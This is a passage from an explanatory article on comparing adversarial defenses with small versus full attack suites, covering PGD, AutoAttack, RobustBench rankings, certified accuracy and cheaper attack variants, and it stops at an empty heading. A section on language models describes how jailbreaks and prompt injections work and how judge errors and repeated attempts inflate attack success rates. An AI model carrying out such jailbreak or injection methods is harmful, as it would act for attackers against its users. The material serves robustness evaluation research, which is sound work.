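# Comparing adversarial defenses with a small attack suite before a full evaluation

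## How defenses are attacked, scored and ranked

An adversarial defense is a change to a machine-learning model, or to the software around it, meant to keep the model working on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers judge a defense by running an attack suite, which is a set of attacks against the same defense, and counting the inputs that none of the attacks breaks. Strong suites take a lot of computing time, so evaluators with many candidate defenses often compare them first with a set of attacks that takes less (the small suite), and save the larger set or larger budget (the full suite) for some of them. The practice developed around image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

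### Adversarial examples and the threat model

A barely noticeable change to a picture can make a classifier assign it a different class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Whether an alteration counts depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. For images, the main limit is ε, the maximum size of the perturbation. If x is a picture with correct label y, an attacker succeeds by finding a perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that makes the classifier give x + δ a label other than y.

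The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single color value. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Its usual ℓ∞ limit is ε = 8/255, which means each color value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Researchers chose these limits so that the true label should stay the same. Most image evaluations also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely.

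Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, robust accuracy therefore means the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the suite. This figure is an upper bound. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, and a badly tuned attack leaves it too high. When a small suite gives a defense a higher robust accuracy than the full suite does, the difference is the small suite's overestimate for that defense.

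The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs, or of harmful requests, on which an attack achieves its goal.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are based on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about the picture.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the color values, which gives the direction in which a small change hurts the model most.
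3. Move the picture a fixed step that way. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every value moves up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed region, project it back to the nearest point inside, and return to step 2.

Each round of PGD replaces the current picture x with P(x + η · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss, η the step size and P the projection. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. An attack's computation is usually measured in queries, where a query is one pass in either direction, so a hundred rounds of PGD take 200 queries per picture.

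PGD takes little compute and is often good enough, but it can fail without any visible sign. A poor step size leaves the search stuck. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make the attack fail. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

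### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, a four-part suite meant to remove both problems and the hand-tuning that went with them.

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD ("Auto-PGD") is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture found so far. The user chooses only the number of rounds, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.
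2. Targeted APGD. This part pushes the picture towards a particular wrong class, and repeats the search for the nine wrong classes that the model rates likeliest. It uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives each class. The loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing and extreme confidence no longer flattens the gradient.
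3. Targeted FAB. Where APGD looks for any adversarial example within ε, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and succeeds if that turns out to be within ε. It too runs against nine target classes.
4. Square Attack. This is a black-box attack, one that sees only the model's output scores. It changes the picture at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. Since it uses no gradients, masked gradients do not stop it.

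The parts run in that order, and each one sees only the pictures that survived the parts before it. The software guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues has a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and only two attacks. The model classified 46 of the 50 correctly to begin with. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of the 46, which left 27. APGD with the other loss, here in its untargeted form, broke one of the 27. Robust accuracy came out at 26 in 50, or 52%, while the ASR among the pictures that the model had got right was 20 in 46, or 43%. (An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 pictures left the model at 58%.)

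Apart from chance, running the attacks in a different order would give the same robust accuracy, because a picture counts as broken if any attack breaks it. The order does affect how much computation the suite needs and how many pictures each attack appears to break, so the single picture credited to the second attack in the example doesn't show how strong that attack is on its own.

Combining attacks helps because they succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack's four attacks run separately left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Together they left 29.35%. For all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defense papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein proposed the suite as the minimal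 test for any new defense.

### RobustBench and its ranking

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 lists 98 robust models, plus one undefended model whose robust accuracy is zero. *VanillaBench* (2026) used the same 98 models and dates them between 2018 and 2024, so the table is useful for tracing how the field developed but of little use for judging very recent defenses.

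To enter the leaderboard, a model must in general have nonzero gradients, must give the same output each time it sees the same input, and must not run an optimization loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to share the trained model. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, the last attack it runs, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Square Attack is a black-box attack and should find little that the white-box attacks missed, so a larger drop means the gradients were probably misleading.

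RobustBench ranks models by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure on record from AutoAttack or any other evaluation it has accepted. This figure equals the AutoAttack score for 82 of the 98 models and differs from it by less than a tenth of a point for ten of the other 16. The agreement is weaker evidence of AutoAttack's reliability than it seems, because the numbers also match when nobody has tried a stronger attack.

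First place in the table depends on whether models are ranked by their AutoAttack scores or their best known scores. MeanSparse, a defense that adds an operator to an already trained model, has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but it ranks second because an attack that accounts for the operator reduced its score to 73.10%. The model in first place, at 73.71%, is the one MeanSparse was added to. The operator therefore appears to add about a point and a half of robustness under AutoAttack alone, but to reduce robustness slightly when the best known scores are used. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but has a best known score of 42.25%, just below the original model's 42.66%.

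The attack that demoted MeanSparse was adaptive, meaning that somebody designed or optimized it against the particular defense under test. AutoAttack is static, meaning that its designers fixed it in advance and it does not change in response to the defense. It computes new perturbations for every model, but uses the same procedure each time.

### Language models: jailbreaks, injections and judges

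Text has no natural ε, so the threat model for a language model must be specified in other terms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break it into a definition of success, a distribution of harmful requests that the test requests come from, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as resources and access.

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse, by rewording the request, adding text to it, or changing settings such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read during its work, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. A program can often verify whether an injection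 succeeded by checking whether the forbidden action took place, but judging a jailbreak usually requires reading the model's answer.

That reading falls to a judge, which takes the request and the response and returns a verdict of success or failure. People can do it, and so can a simple search for tell-tale phrases, but at scale the judge is normally another language model. Image evaluation has nothing comparable, since there a wrong label is simply a wrong label. If α is the true rate of success, the ASR that a judge reports will on average be

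TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally vulnerable, at α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. Such figures arise if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Anyone ranking the two would see a clear winner where there is none.

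Real judges can be much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,000 responses from four open-weight models under attack, and four widely used judges agreed with those labels only slightly more often than chance. This understates how well judges do in ordinary use, because the sample included only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result still matters for ASR, because ASR counts the responses that a judge flags.

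ASR also depends on the requests in the test set. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes questions about dating apps and subscription models that no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. Answering these questions raises a model's ASR even though the answers aren't unsafe.

ASR also depends on the number of attempts. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. That number comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized.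 It reported an ASR of 0.89 for one jailbreak and 0.31 for another, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

In their own test, repeating the unmodified requests 50 times at a high randomness setting gave an ASR of 0.83 on a version of Llama 2, which had been considered one of the safer models. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 0.88, under a different judge. Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes, because the judge may wrongly flag any of the extra responses as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relies most on repetition had the highest ASR before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

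### Comparing two rankings

Evaluators check whether a small suite orders defenses the same way as a full suite by running both on the same defenses and computing a rank correlation. The correlation is between −1 (the reverse order) and 1 (the same order).

Kendall's tau works on pairs. A pair of defenses is concordant if both suites prefer the same one and discordant if they disagree. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Take four invented defenses:

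| Defense | Robust accuracy, small suite | Robust accuracy, full suite | Rank, small suite | Rank, full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 51% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 58% | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 56% | 53% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 50% | 48% | 4 | 4 |

Four defenses make six pairs. The suites rank two pairs, A and B and A and C, in opposite orders, and rank the other four pairs in the same order. Tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

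Spearman's coefficient uses the ranks themselves. With d as the difference between a defense's two ranks and n as the number of defenses, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and the coefficient is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Because the differences are squared, one large displacement lowers the coefficient more than several small ones with the same total. If A had fallen to 20% under the full suite and finished last, tau would be 0 and Spearman's coefficient −0.2, even though the small suite would still have put B, C and D in the right order relative to each other.

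Neither coefficient depends on how far apart the scores are. The small suite overestimates A's score by 11 points and the others by two or three, and A falls in the ranking because its overestimate is so much larger. If all four scores had been 11 points too high, both coefficients would be 1.

### Why evaluations run in stages

Researchers usually run a small suite on all the candidates, then a full suite on some of them, and then an adaptive attack on the finalists. For image classifiers, the full suite is normally AutoAttack and the small one is a reduced version of it. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it posed little threat to the models under test, and cut APGD from 100 iterations to 40 to save computing power. It reported accuracies about half a percentage point above those on RobustBench.

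Researchers economize because a full evaluation takes so many queries. An image that no attack breaks takes 200 queries in the first part of AutoAttack, 1,800 in the second and 5,000 in the last, before counting FAB. For a model with 60% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that comes to more than 40 million queries, and the total rises with better defenses because more images go through every attack. Adaptive attacks also take human effort. RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardize by definition. Someone has to work out how each defense operates and build an attack around it, then repeat most of that work for the next defense.

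## What a small suite can and cannot establish

Robust accuracy under any attack suite is an upper bound on a defense's true robust accuracy. A small suite can therefore prove that a defense is too weak, but never that it is strong enough. Nor can it prove that one defense is better than another without further evidence.

### Passing and failing a required level

Let S be the small suite and T the full suite, and suppose that T includes every attack in S. An image that survives T has then also survived S, so robust accuracy can't be higher under T than under S. True robust accuracy allows for every permitted perturbation, including all those that the attacks in T find, so it can't be higher than either score:

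true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S.

Suppose a project needs a defense with at least 50% robust accuracy. A candidate that scores 47% under S has failed and doesn't need to be run under T. If a candidate scores 53% under S, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 53%. If it then scores 51% under T, the range only narrows to 0 to 51%. For language models, the small suite gives a minimum instead of a maximum, because it measures ASR. If a model is allowed to fail on at most 5% of requests, it can be rejected once a small suite succeeds on 6%.

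An upper bound on robust accuracy can be far above the true value. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compared three attacks on one published CIFAR-10 defense. The PGD attack from the defense's original evaluation left a robust accuracy of 32.32%, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. Croce and Hein's four attacks combined left 0.28% on the same defense. All four numbers are valid upper bounds.

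An attack can also miss an adversarial example on a small network, where the search ought to be easy. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues attacked an image of a handwritten eight with 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

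The argument assumes that T includes S, but a longer run of an attack doesn't always include a shorter one. Auto-PGD places its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the total rounds, so a run of 40 rounds and a run of 100 cut the step size at different times and take different paths. The longer run is usually stronger, but the shorter one may break an image that the longer one misses. Evaluators can restore the guarantee by counting an image as broken if either run breaks it.

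The attack successes also have to be real. For an image, this is easy to confirm by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier on the result. For a language model, the judge may be wrong, so a failing score doesn't show that the defense failed until someone has confirmed enough of the flagged responses.

### When a lead survives

Most early comparisons are meant to find the better of several defenses, and for that the upper bound isn't enough. Write S(A) and T(A) for defense A's robust accuracy under the two suites, and O(A) for its overestimate, so that T(A) = S(A) − O(A). Subtracting the same equation for B gives

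T(A) − T(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] − [O(A) − O(B)].

A therefore stays ahead of B only if its lead under the small suite is larger than its overestimate minus B's. In these three invented cases, A scores 60% under the small suite and B scores 54%, so the lead is always six points:

| Case | A's overestimate | B's overestimate | Difference | A, full suite | B, full suite | Is A still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
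| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 51% | 49% | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 48% | 49% | No |
| 3 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 35% | 30% | Yes |

The small suite's estimates are much further off in case 3 than in case 2, but in case 3 it ranks the defenses correctly. In case 1, the suite overestimates A by more than A's lead over B, but A still wins because B also loses five points.

The small suite measures A's lead over B but not how much it overestimates each defense's robustness. Without other evidence, the overestimate could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points for A and from 0 to 54 for B. A's true accuracy might be zero while B's is 54%, so no lead is safe, however large. If an evaluator knows from experience that overestimates for this kind of defense range from 3 to 8 points, the two overestimates can differ by at most 5 points. A lead of 6 points is then enough, provided that the new defenses behave like the earlier ones.

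It can also be enough to run the full suite on the leader alone. B cannot score higher under T than under S, so if T(A) is above S(B), A wins under the full suite. This is not enough in case 1, because A's 51% under T is below B's 54% under S. It would be enough if B had scored 50% under S.

That shortcut shows only which defense is ahead under T. An attack outside T might still defeat A. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attacker as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attacker. In terms of accuracy, a model's obscurity to a small suite is the overestimate plus any further loss of accuracy that the full suite misses. A is truly more robust than B only if its measured lead exceeds its obscurity minus B's, and attacks alone can't give an upper bound on that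 difference.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. It is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a program has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's score under any attack suite, even a small one, then A is more robust than B on those test images, and no future attack within the same threat model can reverse that.

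One way to get such proofs is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues use for training. It replaces each color value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes the range each neuron could take, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is safe.

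In a toy example, a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5, and the correct class leads the only other class by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2, which comes to 0.7. With ε = 0.1, each pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The lead is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.6, where it is 0.2. Because that is still positive, no attack can succeed. With ε = 0.2, the smallest lead is −0.3, so the proof fails.

In this one-layer example, a failed proof means that an adversarial example exists. In a deep network, a proof can fail even when there is no adversarial example, because IBP treats the neurons' ranges as independent and so allows for combinations that no real image produces. Exact solvers avoid this problem but can take a very long time. Gowal and colleagues limited theirs to ten minutes per image, tried a simpler method if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. Certified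 accuracy can therefore be lower than the model's true accuracy under attack.

A network's certified accuracy depends on the method of proof. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with IBP and then certified it with three methods. At ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74%, and a third method only 2.23%. The last two methods usually give tighter bounds, but this network had learned weights that suited IBP. All three figures are correct lower bounds for the same network, so a low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a defense is weak, just as a high score under attack doesn't prove that it is strong.

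Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank models differently. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training with larger perturbations raised a network's verified accuracy but lowered its accuracy under PGD, both at the smallest perturbation limit tested. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were not highly correlated across models. The only safe comparison is between one defense's certified accuracy and the other's accuracy under attack. Comparing two certified scores shows which model is easier to verify, which may not be the more robust one.

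Some certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input, gives a lower bound that holds only with high probability, though *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that the evaluator can make that probability as high as desired. Extending a certificate from the test images to new ones also requires an assumption about the data. The proof in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.

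### Nine defenses on MNIST

Croce and Hein give results for a group of defenses in which a certificate establishes which one ranks first. The data are from MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and ε is 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table adds certified accuracy for the two models trained for it. The first certified accuracy is from Croce and Hein and the second is from Gowal and colleagues.

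| Defense | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 95.32% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| IBP | 94.79% | 92.88% | 92.83% | 91.95% |
| TRADES | 93.60% | 92.97% | 92.81% | – |
| MMA training | 94.58% | 91.42% | 91.40% | – |
| Level sets | 99.10% | 90.86% | 90.85% | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% | – |
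| Diverse generated attacks | 94.05% | 88.00% | 87.99% | – |
| Fast adversarial training | 86.68% | 83.07% | 82.93% | – |
| Manifold mapping | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |

CROWN-IBP is the method of Zhang and colleagues, which combines IBP with the tighter CROWN bounds during training. At least 93.32% of the test images are safe on this model. Square Attack alone leaves every one of the eight rivals below that level, and the closest, TRADES, ends at 92.97%. That is enough to prove that CROWN-IBP is the most robust of the nine on these images. The other three parts of AutoAttack add nothing to the proof, and neither would any attack that somebody invents later. (The margin over TRADES is 35 images, so whether it would hold on a fresh set of digits is a separate, statistical question.)

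Square Attack can take far more queries than APGD with cross-entropy, but the evaluator doesn't have to finish it. A rival defense's accuracy falls below 93.32% once it misclassifies 669 of the 10,000 images, so the attack can stop there.

None of the other attacks could have done this alone. APGD with cross-entropy and targeted APGD bring the same three of the eight rivals below 93.32%, and FAB brings only two. An evaluator who used only APGD with cross-entropy would also have picked the wrong winner. Under that attack, the level-set defense scores 99.10%, 3.78 points ahead of CROWN-IBP, but it falls to 90.85% under AutoAttack. APGD with cross-entropy therefore overestimates the level-set defense by 8.25 points and CROWN-IBP by only 1.36. The difference of 6.89 points is larger than the level-set defense's lead, so the order reverses.

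Attacks and proofs together can confine a model's true robust accuracy to a narrow range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had already used adversarial examples to bound a network's error from below and certificates to bound it from above. True robust accuracy lies between 91.95% and 92.83% for the IBP model and between 93.32% and 93.96% for CROWN-IBP. The ranges don't overlap, so CROWN-IBP is the more robust of the two.

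Comparisons like this are rare because few models have good certificates. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ε = 8/255, the best model of Zhang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 33.06% and classified only 46% of unaltered images correctly. At the time, ordinary adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images and come with no proof of robustness, kept well over 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a certified accuracy of 33% can't establish that a model is more robust than those. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and estimates a ceiling of 67.49%. The 2017 figure is for ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

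Evaluators also can't simply add a certificate to a finished model. Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and measured 96.27% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.88% for their own IBP model. The PGD-trained network might have been the more robust of the two, but they couldn't certify it beyond trivial bounds within their time limits.

### The assumption that overestimates are similar

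Someone running an early comparison may argue that this doesn't matter much, because they only need the order of the defenses, not exact scores, to decide which to keep. On this view, if the small suite overstates the robustness of every defense, the order should stay the same.

If a small suite overestimates every defense's robustness by the same amount, the errors cancel and the ranking is still correct. More generally, one defense's lead over another is safe if it exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest overestimates in the group. Trusting the ranking therefore means assuming that the overestimates are similar, and whether they are depends on the particular suite and defenses.

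For the nine MNIST models, the claim holds for one attack but not for another. Square Attack overestimates robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack by 0 to 0.16 points, while APGD with cross-entropy overestimates it by 0.79 to 30.50 points. Kendall's tau with the AutoAttack ranking is therefore higher for Square Attack (0.94) than for APGD (0.61). Square Attack misorders only one pair, IBP and TRADES, which AutoAttack separates by two images.

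A small suite is also likely to overestimate some defenses more than others when they work in different ways. A defense can raise its score by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for a given attack to find, and only the second increases the overestimate. Uesato and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PixelDefend, which cleans up each picture before classifying it, and with an adversarially trained network. In the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend scored 75% and the adversarially trained network 47%. The attack on PixelDefend had been built on the undefended classifier because gradients vanish as they pass back through the long cleaning process.

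The researchers then used SPSA, an attack that estimates a useful direction from small random changes to the image instead of using exact gradients. PixelDefend's accuracy dropped to about 10%. On the adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. PGD had therefore overestimated PixelDefend's accuracy by about 65 points more than the adversarially trained network's, although PixelDefend's lead was only 28 points. This shows that a very large lead can disappear, but it doesn't prove that adversarial training is better, because the adversarially trained network's 47% is also only an upper bound.

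*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a milder version of the same thing when it scored a large collection of image classifiers with two protocols for adversarial robustness, one of them AutoAttack. Average robustness was 0.20 under the other protocol and 0.04 under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64 because the drop was uneven. Nearly all the models fell to near zero under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained ones kept scores of around 0.6 to 0.7. Some of the changes in rank probably mean little, since so many models had almost the same score near zero.

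Picking the top-ranked defense makes the problem of overestimated robustness worse. A defense can rank first in an early comparison because it is robust or because the small suite is bad at attacking it, so defenses near the top will tend to have large overestimates. The level-set defense ranked first because the suite was bad at attacking it. The average overestimate for the whole group is therefore a poor guide to the overestimate for the top-ranked defense, which the evaluator is about to choose.

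A practical check is to run both suites on a few defenses of each kind and see how much the overestimates of robustness vary. The result applies only to defenses and data like those checked. For example, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models, but on CIFAR-10 it was usually much weaker than targeted APGD.

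## Ways to make an attack suite smaller

The number of queries in an attack suite is roughly the product of five numbers: test images, perturbation sizes, attacks, runs per attack and queries per run. An attack makes several runs on the same image when it restarts from different random points or aims at one wrong class after another. Evaluators can cut any of the five, and because the numbers multiply, halving two of them leaves a quarter of the cost. (The product is a ceiling, since AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds.)

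Cutting attacks, runs or queries leaves more images unbroken, which raises robust accuracy, usually by more for some defenses than for others. Cutting test images makes the score noisier without biasing it. Testing only one perturbation size gives the right score for that size, but that score may be misleading about other sizes.

### Leaving out attacks

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They attacked four defended models with the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the success rate and the average number of queries per image after each part. A WideResNet-28-10, a PreActResNet-18 and an XCiT-L12 are ordinary adversarially trained networks. The fourth model uses k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and so gives attackers misleading gradients. The table shows their results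 for the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 8/255.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all | Queries per image (PreActResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 186 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,260 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 2,859 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 5,792 |

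On the three standard models, FAB and Square Attack together broke one image that the two APGD attacks had missed. An evaluator who stopped after targeted APGD would have used 78% fewer queries on the PreActResNet and reported the same success rate. Under the ℓ2 norm, FAB and Square Attack broke no additional images on any of the three models.

Under ℓ∞, the order of the standard models is the same at every stage, with the WideResNet the hardest to attack and the XCiT the easiest. Under ℓ2, the XCiT is harder to attack than the PreActResNet, but the order again stays the same as more attacks run. This is weak evidence, because three models have only six possible orders. The PreActResNet and the XCiT also come close to swapping under ℓ∞, where the gap between them shrinks from 15 images after one attack to five after all four.

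Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all model's robust accuracy by almost eleven points. Compared with the full suite, the first attack alone overestimates this model's robust accuracy by 22.2 points and the standard models' by 1.6 to 3.6. Running both APGD attacks still overestimates the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy by 10.9 points, but the standard models' by at most 0.1. The ranking stayed the same only because the k-winners-take-all model was far behind from the start. A defense with the same 10.9-point overestimate but 68% robust accuracy after the two attacks would have ranked first of the four defenses compared, ahead of the WideResNet, and then dropped to 57% under the full suite, behind the XCiT.

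Melis and colleagues recommend using just the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and running the whole suite when there is reason to suspect misleading gradients. But an evaluator may not suspect anything. Running Square Attack on a few of the surviving images would be a safeguard that takes little computation. On the k-winners-take-all model, it broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived everything else, so running it on ten of them would have had a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

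They also switched off AutoAttack's random starting point and its averaging of gradients over several randomly transformed copies of the image, a step meant for defenses that behave randomly. Neither refinement changed the final success rate on a standard model by more than 0.2 points.

### Fewer queries, restarts and target classes

Once the attacks are chosen, longer runs, more starting points and more target classes all draw on the same compute budget, so increasing one means reducing another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) shows how poor the results of this trade-off can be. It compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and allowed each one at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. One of its measures, optimality, is how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found.

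On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes to an image), the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9% for optimality, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The original starts from one random point and the library's version from five. APGD looks for an adversarial example at a fixed ε, so the benchmark had to run it at several values of ε to find the smallest that worked. With five starts at each value, the library's version used up its passes before trying the smaller ones.

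A different risk with short attacks is that one that is fast on one data set may be weak on another. Under the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change, the VFGA attack succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of about 400 passes, a fifth as many as the best attack used. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, VFGA succeeded on only 63.6%.

Some suites reduce all three at once. The attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) temporarily lets the perturbation exceed ε, then brings it back within it.

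1. Run ordinary PGD and note which wrong classes the model now rates likeliest. The attack aims at only a few of them, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. AutoAttack's targeted APGD aims at nine.
2. For each target, run up to 150 rounds in blocks of 30, halving the step size α at the start of each block.
3. During the first third of a block, let the perturbation reach ε + α. Two thirds of the way through, tighten the limit to ε − α for one round. Otherwise keep it at ε.
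4. After every round, project the picture back to within ε and check whether the model misclassifies it. Only these pictures count, so every success respects the original limit.
5. Restart up to five times, but after the first restart only on images that the previous attempt had nearly broken.

Pan and colleagues tested constraint relaxation on 105 models from RobustBench. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. On one CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 67.73% using 5,344 forward and 1,322 backward passes per image, while constraint relaxation gave 67.55% using 104 forward and 62 backward passes. They reported that AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor for the two highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models.

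Most of the extra successes are not due to luck. On the same model, constraint relaxation succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on those 18 another 100 times with different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time.

Relaxing the limit seems to explain little of the saving, however. When Pan and colleagues removed only the relaxation from the attack, robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points on the six models they tried, but it stayed within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figure on every model. Most of the saving must therefore come from targeting fewer classes, restarting only on near misses and leaving out Square Attack. Square Attack alone accounts for roughly 3,400 of the 5,344 forward passes in the example above.

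Leaving out Square Attack was also fairly safe on these models, since RobustBench generally excludes defenses with zero gradients. The results give little evidence of how constraint relaxation would do against a defense like k-winners-take-all, where including Square Attack changed the outcome.

A smaller suite can also correct the full suite's ranking. AutoAttack puts a defense based on adaptive smoothing at 68.06%, ahead of the model that scored 67.73%. Constraint relaxation lowers the first to 67.35% and the second to 67.55%, which reverses their order. Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower scores are closer to the truth, but a stronger attack could reverse the order again.

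### Fewer test images

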